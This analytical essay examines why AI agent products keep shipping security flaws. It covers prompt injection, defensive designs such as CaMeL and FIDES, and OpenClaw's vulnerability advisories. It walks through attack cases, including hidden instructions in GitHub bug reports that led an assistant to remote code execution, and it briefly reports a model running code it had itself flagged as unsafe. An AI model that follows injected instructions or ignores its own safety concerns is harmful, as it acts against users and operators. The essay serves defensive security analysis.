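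Developers also have to divide their attention between security and getting an agent to work at all. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), teams that run agents ranked security and privacy below the quality and correctness of the output. Yet 69% of the systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though that figure comes from fewer than 30 systems. The paper explains the ranking partly by noting that about half the systems serve a company's own employees. But an agent used only by employees may well read emails and documents from outsiders.

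### Misplaced trust in model output

A developer who always escapes visitors' comments before putting them in a web page may not escape a chatbot's answer, because the answer comes from the developer's own product. But a visitor may have got the chatbot to include a script in that answer. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes this case and attributes it to implicit trust in the system's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the broader criticism that developers rely on the model's judgement for limits that the software's architecture should enforce. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere argue that developers must treat the model as an untrusted component.

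This is good advice, but it doesn't measure what developers believe. The data on MCP servers don't settle the matter either. In the study of taint-style vulnerabilities, an attacker could trigger 40 of the 53 recorded flaws through the model's tool calls, so the dangerous value would usually arrive in an argument the model had written. Only 7% of the study's 1,856 tool descriptions included any security guidance, and the researchers conclude that developers implicitly leave defence to the model. That would be unwise, because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made the harmful call in 57% of their attack attempts when it had no extra guidance.

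However, the developers may not have thought about defence. A missing path check looks the same whether the developer trusted the model, had never heard of path traversal or was in a hurry. Researchers could test for misplaced trust by repeating Braz's code review study with a single flaw, showing half the reviewers a value from a web form and the other half the same value in a model's tool call. If fewer reviewers caught the flaw in the tool call, that would be direct evidence that developers trust models too much.

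### IBM Research's two penetration tests

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what developers believed. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a product to find its weaknesses. The IBM Research team tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 and afterwards asked their developers what protections they had put in place.

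One product was an assistant for fixing bugs in code on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, the assistant read the report and its comments, looked for the cause in a copy of the code, and proposed a fix. It could also run a limited set of terminal commands. The testers found that anyone who could file a bug report could plant instructions in it that were hidden from people reading it on GitHub. If the report contradicted the code, the assistant often followed the report. Some permitted commands could start other programs, which gave the testers remote code execution on the assistant's server. From there they could reach stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

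The other product was a platform where customers could build chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them at a public address. Two of the tools ran Python code on the platform's own servers with very few restrictions. In one test, the model identified the code it was generating as potentially unsafe, then ran it anyway. The code ran in a poorly isolated environment where files could remain between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data. The platform's makers saw it as a place to experiment and expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent to real use, but customers could hardly have isolated servers that the platform ran.

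The GitHub assistant's developers said that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but users can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see. The developers also thought it was enough to compare the text of each command with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, a kind of filter that also failed in Flowise. They assumed that the existing cloud systems were secure enough because other applications already ran there. Those systems checked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, but the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service and raised no alarm.

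These developers knew that running commands was risky, since they had built a filter to limit it. They misjudged what the filter could do, much as the contest teams misjudged encryption. Their faith in the cloud monitoring is closer to misplaced trust in the agent, because they were watching for outsiders and didn't see that an outsider could act through the agent. The remark about consent is harder to interpret, because it could be an honest mistake or a way of making the user responsible. The second reading would fit the economic explanation.

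Two products are too few to show how common such beliefs are, and developers explaining themselves after such a test have some reason to make their choices sound deliberate. But both products went through stricter development and review than open-source agents usually do, so the reviewers presumably missed the problems too.

### Whether ready-made components can replace knowledge

Eykholt and colleagues argue that agents can now be attacked in more ways than typical developers and users have the expertise to handle. They want researchers to respond with "plug-and-play" protection rather than more training for every developer. One example is a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple function call.

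Developers have a lot to know. The shop's support agent alone could have five of the old kinds of flaw as well as prompt injection. Most of the contest teams misunderstood something, even though their task was much narrower.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also looks beyond the individual developer, attributing the recurrence of vulnerabilities across unrelated projects to gaps in the MCP specification that leave each developer to make separate security decisions. Insufficient input validation was the most common cause of the vulnerabilities in its dataset. A clearer specification would help with decisions that all servers share, such as how to check who is connecting, but developers would still have to write their own servers' SQL queries.

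Somebody still has to know enough to choose ready-made components and to notice when they are missing. In the password experiment, half the students in each group used Spring, a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords securely. Among students given the instruction, three of the five Spring users stored passwords securely, compared with one of the five who used a framework without such a function. None of the five Spring users who weren't given the instruction called the function. The function seems to have helped only people who already knew they needed it.

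The GitHub assistant's developers might have ignored a ready-made sandbox for the same reason, since they thought their cloud systems already protected them. Ready-made protections can also be hard to set up. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had sandboxes and permission lists for many of its parts, but its main session ran outside the sandbox by default. Its permission rules applied at several levels with a complicated order of precedence, so users could leave a gap without realising it.

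Security components such as sandboxes reduce how many people need expert knowledge and how much the others need. A manager can insist on a sandbox without being able to build one. Turning the protection on by default would reduce the need further, but developers would still have to make some choices. The maker of a sandbox can block the network and hide files outside the sandbox, but can't know which customer records a particular agent should be able to read. The developer who connects the agent to the database has to decide that, and will probably allow too much if they don't understand that a stranger's text can influence what the agent asks for.

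## The case that prompt injection has no structural fix

Weak incentives, unsafe defaults and gaps in knowledge can each explain why a developer doesn't use a known fix. Prompt injection, however, may have no fix. If so, even a vendor with expert staff and strong incentives to be careful can't remove the weakness.

This explanation covers fewer flaws than the others, because developers can fix the old flaws in an agent's tools no matter what the model has read. It accounts for more of the overall problem if a larger share of recorded flaws involve prompt injection.

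### Why a language model has no parameterised query

A database engine settles what a parameterised query does before it handles the visitor's value, but a language model has no such stage. As David C explains in the NCSC's post, the model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. That text includes both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. A developer can write "treat the following as data" above the email, but that sentence is only more text. It makes an injection less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

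The fact that a language model receives both instructions and data as tokens doesn't by itself prove that prompt injection has no structural fix. Instructions and data are also both bytes in a computer's memory, which made buffer overflows so dangerous. Hardware makers responded by building processors that can mark regions of memory as data and refuse to run code from them. Model developers could mark tokens in a similar way.

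The harder problem is what the model should do with the mark. A processor can refuse to execute data, but a model can't summarise an email it ignores completely. The email has to influence the output, and it is hard to say which kinds of influence count as following an instruction. If a customer writes "please send it to my office instead", a support agent might be right to act on that for the customer's own order but wrong to do so for anyone else's.

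### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the records.

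By Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. It then acted with two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use. A list of forbidden file names wouldn't have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, so a user without one for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it.

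The shop's support agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can read orders and send email on the shop's behalf, and it acts partly on what customers write. But capabilities would help the agent less than they would help the compiler. The compiler's code would always use the user's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics. A model has no fixed code to make that choice, so if it holds capabilities for two customers' records, a sentence in a delivery note can affect which one it uses.

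David C therefore advises developers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. When estimating possible damage, they should assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

### Attempts to separate instructions inside the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that a user's request outranks a sentence on a web page. They can also mark untrusted text with special characters or an unusual encoding and tell the model not to follow instructions in that text.

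*ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model itself. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates the lists for tokens that belong to data. The same word then has one representation in an instruction and another in an email, and an attacker can't change that by choosing different words. But the model still has to learn from training how to treat each representation, and no ordinary code makes it treat them differently.

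*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers could bypass twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Attacks on most of the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

Even a low failure rate is a problem when an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be above 99%, so the model must have resisted some attacks very consistently. Parameterised queries, by contrast, block SQL injection however many times an attacker tries.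 The paper also quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Newer models do much better against known attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five models on 949 cases containing injections. With no added protection, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, but in 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this result does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks came from a fixed set and a determined attacker would adapt.

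### Designs that assume the model will fail

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues start from the assumption that some injections will get through to the model. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees:

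| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can only do what the developer listed |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads untrusted text | An injection can change the wording of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
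| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The second model can return false information |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary code runs | An injection can change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The product removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The answer can't reflect details in the message |

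David C passes on a simpler rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

Applied strictly, the rule would stop the shop's support agent from finishing its job. After reading the courier's tracking page, the agent would have only the courier's privileges, and the shop doesn't let couriers send email from its account. The dual LLM design avoids this by having one model read the page and a second model, which never sees the page, decide to send the email.

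### How CaMeL handles one email

Willison had proposed the dual LLM design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends it with labels on data and checks by ordinary code. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a small task. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the assistant's plan looks like this:

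```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message, answer_type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

The first model, the planner, writes this program from the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and never receives the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line.

The first line fetches the email and stores it. CaMeL attaches two kinds of label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues. Here the source is an email that an outsider could have written.

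The second line sends the email to the other model, the reader, which has no tools. Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's other messages. The reader can't forward anything, and the planner has already written a program with no such step. The hidden instructions can at most make the reader return the wrong address. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email whether or not it is correct.

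Before running the third line, the interpreter calls a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the tool call. Willison's example policy allows email only to a trusted recipient, so the reminder goes out if Bob's address is already in a list the user trusts. Otherwise, the assistant can ask the user to approve it. Willison's original design would have sent the message to whatever address the reader returned.

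The label for permitted readers matters more when the assistant sends a document. A policy can then block the assistant from sending a private file to anyone without permission to read it, even if the plan includes that step.

Much of this is old security engineering. Narisetty and colleagues compare the interpreter's check to a reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof piece of code that examines every access to a system. James P. Anderson described the idea in 1972, in an Air Force study that also gave an early account of buffer overflows.

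### The cost in completed tasks

The best-known test of such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the types of attack it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

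CaMeL fails some tasks because its planner has to write its program before any tool returns a result. An ordinary agent can adjust to what a tool returns, but CaMeL's planner needs the output format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an output description to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

Even then, they measured a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that one agent divides among four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so refused actions can't account for these losses. A real product with policies would probably complete even fewer tasks or interrupt its users more often.

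*CaMeLoT* suggests checking the planner's program against some of the rules before any tool runs, to reduce wasted work. For example, if a program would isolate a computer without the required approval, the planner can add the missing step immediately instead of letting the program fail near the end.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the least favourable result. On a new set of attacks, attackers succeeded least often against CaMeL (2.5%), but it completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which filters what the agent reads, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let one attack through and completed 11 tasks, while PromptArmor let three through and completed 36. Many companies would choose the filter on those numbers, although it might do much worse against an attacker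 who had studied how it worked.

Researchers have not yet tested most designs that check an agent's actions as rigorously as Nasr and colleagues tested defences inside the model. Narisetty and colleagues began with Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. This was one modest attack on one weak model, and the researchers' company builds similar security tools.

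### Where the protection stops

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL, in which a coordinator copied text from a database agent into a request to a notification agent. The coordinator treated the text as data, but the notification agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. An injection in the database could therefore change what the notification agent did. Kern's `getWidgetsBy` function, which was safe only with trusted input, had the same problem.

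The proposed remedy closely resembles a parameterised query. The coordinator sends a fixed instruction in one field and any values from tools in another, and the interpreter rejects an instruction that contains tool output. In the 949 test cases, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on average when each agent used CaMeL separately, and the new arrangement stopped them all. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

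Even when an agent separates instructions from data, attackers can exploit it if it mixes trusted and untrusted data. For example, an agent may rely on a comment's listed author to decide how seriously to take the comment. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that several widely used agents don't keep such details apart from text that strangers write. Defences that stopped nearly all the injected instructions in the paper's tests let through up to half of the attacks on data.

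An injection can cause harm without any forbidden action. It can make the model reading it produce a misleading summary, which a person may then act on. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent this.

### What products have adopted

In May 2026 Microsoft added label tracking to its Agent Framework through a component called FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. Anyone can file a report, so the tool that fetches reports labels them untrusted. The developer has declared that the tool for writing files doesn't accept untrusted content, so once the model has read a report, the framework blocks that tool or asks a person to approve the call. It also blocks public comments after the model has read a private file. The model may still follow a hidden instruction, but the framework can still block the dangerous call.

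FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. They also have to label each source of data, because the framework treats anything without a label as trusted and public, which is an unsafe default for a security feature. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but a single forgotten label could then block tools for the rest of a task, and some developers would probably respond by turning FIDES off. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also describes prototypes for GitHub's command-line coding agent and for MCP.

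Google's Chrome borrows less from CaMeL. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Parker, of Chrome's security team, writes that the model planning the agent's actions still reads web pages and is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can act on during a task, and the agent is supposed to ask the user before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

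The critic is also a language model, and it can misjudge an action. Google Cloud describes it as vetoing a hijacked action "instantly", but Parker more cautiously presents it as one layer among several. Chrome's planner can hardly avoid reading web pages, because an agent can't know which buttons to press on a site it has never seen.

### Whether this counts as a fix

These designs can reasonably be called a structural fix for the system as a whole. Parameterised queries changed how applications sent input to databases, without making the databases any better at recognising malicious input. CaMeL likewise changes the system around the model rather than the model itself, so that no wording in an email can add a step to the plan. Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, but the loss is smaller with stronger models and may continue to shrink.

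The opposing view is that the parameterised query took away visitors' ability to write SQL, which no shop wanted them to have. But people often do want an agent to act on what it reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the dual LLM design can't handle a task whose steps are in untrusted text, such as installing a program by following instructions on a stranger's website. The planner would have to read the instructions to know the steps, which the design is meant to prevent.

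Coding agents would lose a great deal. In the safest version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the agent never reads outside code or its documentation. It sees only a formal list of the functions it can call, perhaps with names limited to 30 characters, and most programmers would struggle to work that way.

Many tasks fall between these extremes. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the user's calendar. CaMeL can do this because the planner can write both outcomes into the program in advance. A stranger can still add an event to the calendar, but the user asked for that. Replying to an email with whatever information the sender wants is harder, because the sender then chooses what the assistant looks up. Somebody has to decide which information the sender may have, as a company would also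 have to do with a human assistant.

For a product with a few predictable jobs, like the shop's support agent, the first view seems right. A developer could write its plans and policies in advance and lose little. If the vendor doesn't, it is probably for the familiar reasons of incentives, defaults and knowledge. For an agent that should handle any request and learn from anything it reads, the second view is still correct. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they ran on current kinds of language model, and none of these 2026 results overturns that. They recommended building agents for specific applications instead. Vendors have an obvious reason to prefer general-purpose agents, because they can sell one product to customers with very different jobs.

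## How many recorded flaws already have a known fix

If most recorded flaws in agent products have a standard fix, the lack of a structural fix for prompt injection can't be the main reason those flaws exist. The most detailed public record for testing this comes from one product, OpenClaw. Researchers have reported hundreds of flaws in it, and anyone can read the repairs because it is open source.

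### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw is the personal assistant whose main session ran outside its sandbox by default when IBM's researchers examined it. It runs on the user's computer, and people connect it to their files, email and messaging accounts. It launched as Clawdbot in November 2025 and was renamed twice in January 2026, the first time after a trademark dispute. Within weeks it had 200,000 stars on GitHub. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, called it probably the fastest-growing open-source project in history. It also had 3,400 proposed code changes awaiting a decision, and according to Fort, very few people were checking it for security problems.

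That soon changed. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, collected 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of the product that contained the flaw:

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who is calling | 121 | 25.7% |
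| Message channels | Receive messages from services such as Telegram and Slack | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Separates tools from the rest of the computer | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add abilities that other people have written | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
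| Three other parts | | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway and the message channels account for 240 advisories, or 51%. Only 11 concern the text the model reads, where one would expect to find prompt injection.

### Flaws with a textbook remedy

Suwansathit and colleagues looked most closely at an earlier set of 190 advisories from February, 35 of which were about message channels. Thirteen of the 35 had the same cause. OpenClaw's owner can list the people whose messages it should act on. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, OpenClaw compared this list with the sender's permanent ID and also with their display name, which users can change. The code for Telegram, Discord and several other services contained similar mistakes.

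The fix is to compare only the permanent ID. For Nextcloud Talk, the developers mostly had to delete code. Telegram took more work because many owners had already listed people by username, so the developers also wrote a tool to convert those lists. After the fix, one of OpenClaw's automated tests confirmed that a listed username was no longer enough to get a message through, as the same test had previously confirmed it was.

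Another ten channel advisories described code that accepted incoming requests without properly checking the signature that proves which service sent them. The fix is to check every signature. In tool dispatch, 30 of the February advisories concerned files and processes. Eight described path traversal, seven described SSRF, seven described oversized input that could use up the computer's resources, and eight described unescaped text being put into system files. All four types of flaw also have standard fixes.

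A known fix can still take a lot of work. OpenClaw ran tools in a Docker container, a restricted environment, but passed settings to Docker without first checking whether they removed the restrictions. Adding that check fixed the flaw but took almost 700 lines of new code.

It is less clear whether plugin flaws have a known fix. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the project review skills before publishing them and sign them so that OpenClaw can detect tampering. App stores do both, but a signed skill can still be harmful, and reviewers miss some harmful skills. One malicious skill didn't need a bug in OpenClaw's code because it posed as a finance tool and directed users to install a "required" program that was malware.

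OpenClaw's command policy judged commands by their text, as Flowise's filter did, and a sandbox is a more dependable remedy.

A second study, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), sorted OpenClaw's flaws by kind. It started with 602 advisories published up to 15 May and kept the 446 for which the vulnerable code could be recovered. The clearest cases of old flaws with textbook fixes are path traversal (31), command injection (30), SSRF (20), unsafe handling of links between files (15) and missing authentication (10), which together make up 106 advisories, or 24%. Another 136, or 30%, are mistakes about who is allowed to do what. The remaining 46% are spread over many smaller categories, some of which also have standard fixes.

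### Permission checks in too many places

Permission mistakes are usually easy to fix, because the developer only has to add or correct a check. They kept appearing in OpenClaw because it had no single place for deciding whether to trust a request, and each messaging service, tool and gateway function had its own checks. Suwansathit and colleagues consider this the main structural problem across all 470 advisories.

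Three design decisions in OpenClaw combined to let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Two parts of the program let a tool call choose which server to connect to, and OpenClaw sent its access token to that server. Anyone with the token could then use a third part to change the rules about which commands needed approval. Each decision made some sense if every caller was trustworthy, but no part of the program checked the whole sequence. The developers patched all three.

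Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single checkpoint that takes into account who started a request, which command it would run and with what arguments. This is close to the reference monitor in Anderson's 1972 study. But adding one to a finished product means redesigning it, and each repair to a single check makes the redesign seem less urgent. A smaller version for the message channels would be one shared function for identifying senders, which the researchers say would have prevented all 13 mistakes with names.

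After the first rush of reports, the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 more vulnerabilities, none of them critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Recurring causes included permissions that didn't carry over from one step of a task to the next, and code that checked one resource and then acted on another.

Permission mistakes can also be harder to find automatically than path traversal. A scanner can look for code that builds a file path and never checks where it leads. But if a function lets one user open another user's session, the code may look correct to anyone who doesn't know who should own the session. Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used scanners on 217 of the advisories. Together the scanners flagged 31%, even counting any warning in a file that the fix had changed. With rules written for agents, one scanner's result rose from 14%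 to 75%. The researchers also checked 25 warnings from each scanner on OpenClaw's current code, and only 3 of each 25 were correct.

### Why advisories undercount prompt injection

The 2.3% figure for the context window is a poor measure of how much prompt injection matters, partly because OpenClaw's security policy puts "prompt-injection-only attacks" out of scope unless they also get past a permission check, a sandbox or a similar boundary. Researchers therefore had little reason to report an attack that only manipulated the model. The project's trust page, by contrast, states that "Nothing is out of scope." VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* reports that the documentation tells people to assume injected text can influence the agent and to plan for it.

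The policy is reasonable for a project that wants reports it can act on, but it means the advisories will mostly cover fixable flaws, however many unfixable ones exist. Projects also tend to publish an advisory once they have a patch, which adds to the bias.

The shares also depend on where researchers chose to look. In February, command policy was the largest group, with 24% of advisories. By April it had dropped to third, although its count had risen from 46 to 77 advisories.

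OpenClaw users worry about somewhat different things from the people who report bugs in its code. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 security issues on the project's GitHub page. Among the problems classed as injection, the Reddit posts emphasised prompt injection, while the GitHub issues more often described code that failed to check its input. Across both sources, injection of all kinds made up 17% of the weaknesses and access control 35%. The study didn't test whether anyone could exploit these weaknesses.

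### ACaM's count of attack paths

*ACaM* (November 2026), by Santra, Kirat and colleagues, appears to reach the opposite result. The team, which includes some of the IBM researchers behind the two penetration tests, analysed 43 Python agents from public GitHub repositories. Nine of these combined several agents, and the 43 averaged about six tools each.

Their program, also called ACaM, reads an agent's source code and maps its tools and the channels that carry data between them, such as files, web requests and shared memory. It labels data as public, internal or secret and follows it from one tool to the next. Where the code's structure isn't enough, ACaM uses a language model, for example to judge whether a condition checks a user's privileges, but the model's output can't override facts ACaM has established from the code. ACaM then searches the map for dangerous paths, such as one that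 carries a password to an outside website.

A second program based on a language model reviewed each path. These are the ones it accepted:

| Type of path | Paths | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection | 1,692 | 88.1% |
| Running an attacker's code | 107 | 5.6% |
| SQL injection | 64 | 3.3% |
| Exposed passwords or keys | 16 | 0.8% |
| Access control | 15 | 0.8% |
| SSRF | 6 | 0.3% |
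| XSS and similar output flaws | 4 | 0.2% |
| Other | 16 | 0.8% |

The 1,692 injection paths average 39 per agent, but a path isn't necessarily a bug. ACaM records one whenever outside text can travel through a tool to the model, even if code cleans the text along the way or the model couldn't then do any harm. An agent that reads three websites through three separate tools would have three paths even if its programmers had made no mistakes.

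The reviewing program accepted 99.4% of the paths rated high severity and 98.4% of those rated medium. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model ACaM used by default. TrendAI's researchers could confirm few of the findings that had passed a similar review, but they had to show that a flaw was exploitable, which is much harder than showing that a path exists. Two of the 43 agents produced 85% of the rejected paths. The most common error was treating an agent's internal files as text from outside, when normally only the developer could change them.

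Santra and colleagues manually checked all 123 paths that could run an attacker's code or expose a secret, and found each one in the code. They didn't do the same for the injection paths. ACaM scored 0.98 out of 1 in a test on hidden leaks they had planted, but those were leaks of secrets, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of the injection count.

Some of the other categories need a somewhat different fix from the one usually associated with their names. The main example of SQL injection is an agent whose model writes whole database queries, so the developer has to limit what those queries can access, as with a coding agent's shell tool.

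### Where a flaw sits and how an attacker reaches it

The OpenClaw researchers recorded where each flaw was, while ACaM's figures mostly count the ways outside text can get into an agent. The two sets of figures also cover different software, but both could be right even for the same agent, because one attack may need a prompt injection to reach an old flaw.

Suppose an agent reads web pages and has a tool for deleting old files from a project folder. The tool doesn't check that the file it receives is in that folder. First, text on a stranger's web page gets the model to request the deletion of a file elsewhere on the computer. Then the tool deletes it. The developer could fix either step:

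| | The tool doesn't check the folder | The tool checks the folder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A web page can influence the request** | The stranger can delete any file the agent can reach | The stranger can delete files in the project folder only |
| **A web page can't influence the request** | The stranger can't delete anything this way, but a mistaken request can still delete files elsewhere | Requests can delete files in the project folder only, and the stranger can't make one this way |

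Checking the folder fixes the old flaw and limits the damage, but the stranger can still misuse the tool for its intended job. Keeping the web page away from the request stops this stranger completely, but it leaves the faulty tool in place, and someone else may find another way to reach it.

Suppose the agent reads 20 websites through 20 separate tools. A list of advisories would contain one flaw, while ACaM would report 20 injection paths. Adding the folder check would fix the flaw but leave all 20 paths, because they end at the model. Blocking one website would remove one path, but an attacker could still use any of the other 19. Neither count measures how much danger the agent is in.

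Real attacks combine the steps in the same way. The OpenClaw attack on the access token began with a tool call, which an injected instruction could have caused, but the flaws that made the call dangerous were in ordinary code. Santra and colleagues also built ten working attacks on nine of their agents. In one, a poisoned search result got the model to run code in an interpreter with no sandbox. ACaM classed this as running an attacker's code, although the attack started with prompt injection. Two others needed no decision by the model, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped them. In both, the agents used unsafe deserialization to load files that an attacker could have altered.

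These cases suggest that prompt injection often explains how a stranger can reach an old flaw, but not why the flaw is there. The missing folder check in the deletion tool needs one of the other explanations, but OpenClaw's advisories don't show clearly which. The mistakes with names fit Kern's argument about unsafe interfaces, since developers for different services had no shared safe function to call. They could also come from a gap in knowledge, because the code treated matching by name as a convenience.

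Nobody has counted how many of the 470 advisories describe a flaw that an outsider could reach only through the model. Researchers could find out by checking each one for the access an attacker needs at the start. The share may be large in some kinds of agent software, as it was among the recorded flaws in MCP servers. A structural fix for prompt injection would stop outsiders from exploiting flaws of this kind, even if no one repaired the tools.

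## What made SQL injection and cross-site scripting less common

In 1998 web developers, like the makers of agent products now, had a recurring flaw and a published remedy that few of them used. Most eventually adopted the remedies for SQL injection and, more slowly, for cross-site scripting (XSS). This history is a useful test of the four explanations because incentives, defaults and developers' knowledge all changed in those years.

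### How far they declined

David C writes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites", after a peak around 2010, but gives no figures. heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* also describes it as far less widespread than in the 1990s and 2000s.

The best-known ranking, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), seems to contradict this decline, since it puts XSS first and SQL injection second. MITRE scores each weakness by how many CVE records it caused and how severe they were on average. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), XSS records rose by more than 3,000 in a year and SQL injection records by almost 1,000. Some of that rise comes from better labelling, since publishers named a weakness in 67% of records, up from 53%.

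A count can also rise while a flaw becomes rarer. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applications have an SQL injection flaw, and fifteen years later 10,000 of 200,000 do. The count has grown fivefold, but the share has dropped from 20% to 5%. CVE records cover products that many people install and leave out websites that a company built for itself, which make up much of what David C describes.

WordPress plugins probably account for a large part of the count. Security companies that search them for flaws publish thousands of CVE records a year. Plugin authors have to call an escaping function each time they put text on a page, so XSS is as easy to introduce in a plugin as it was in 2000.

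OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) measures something closer to a rate, using test results that security companies contributed from more than 2.8 million applications. It counts an application once for each weakness, whether the application has four instances or 4,000. Injection fell from third place in 2021 to fifth because two other categories overtook it, which is weak evidence of a decline. It kept its position relative to two more. The category has also included XSS since 2021, so its older rankings aren't comparable. More informatively, OWASP describes XSS as high in frequency and low in impact, and SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

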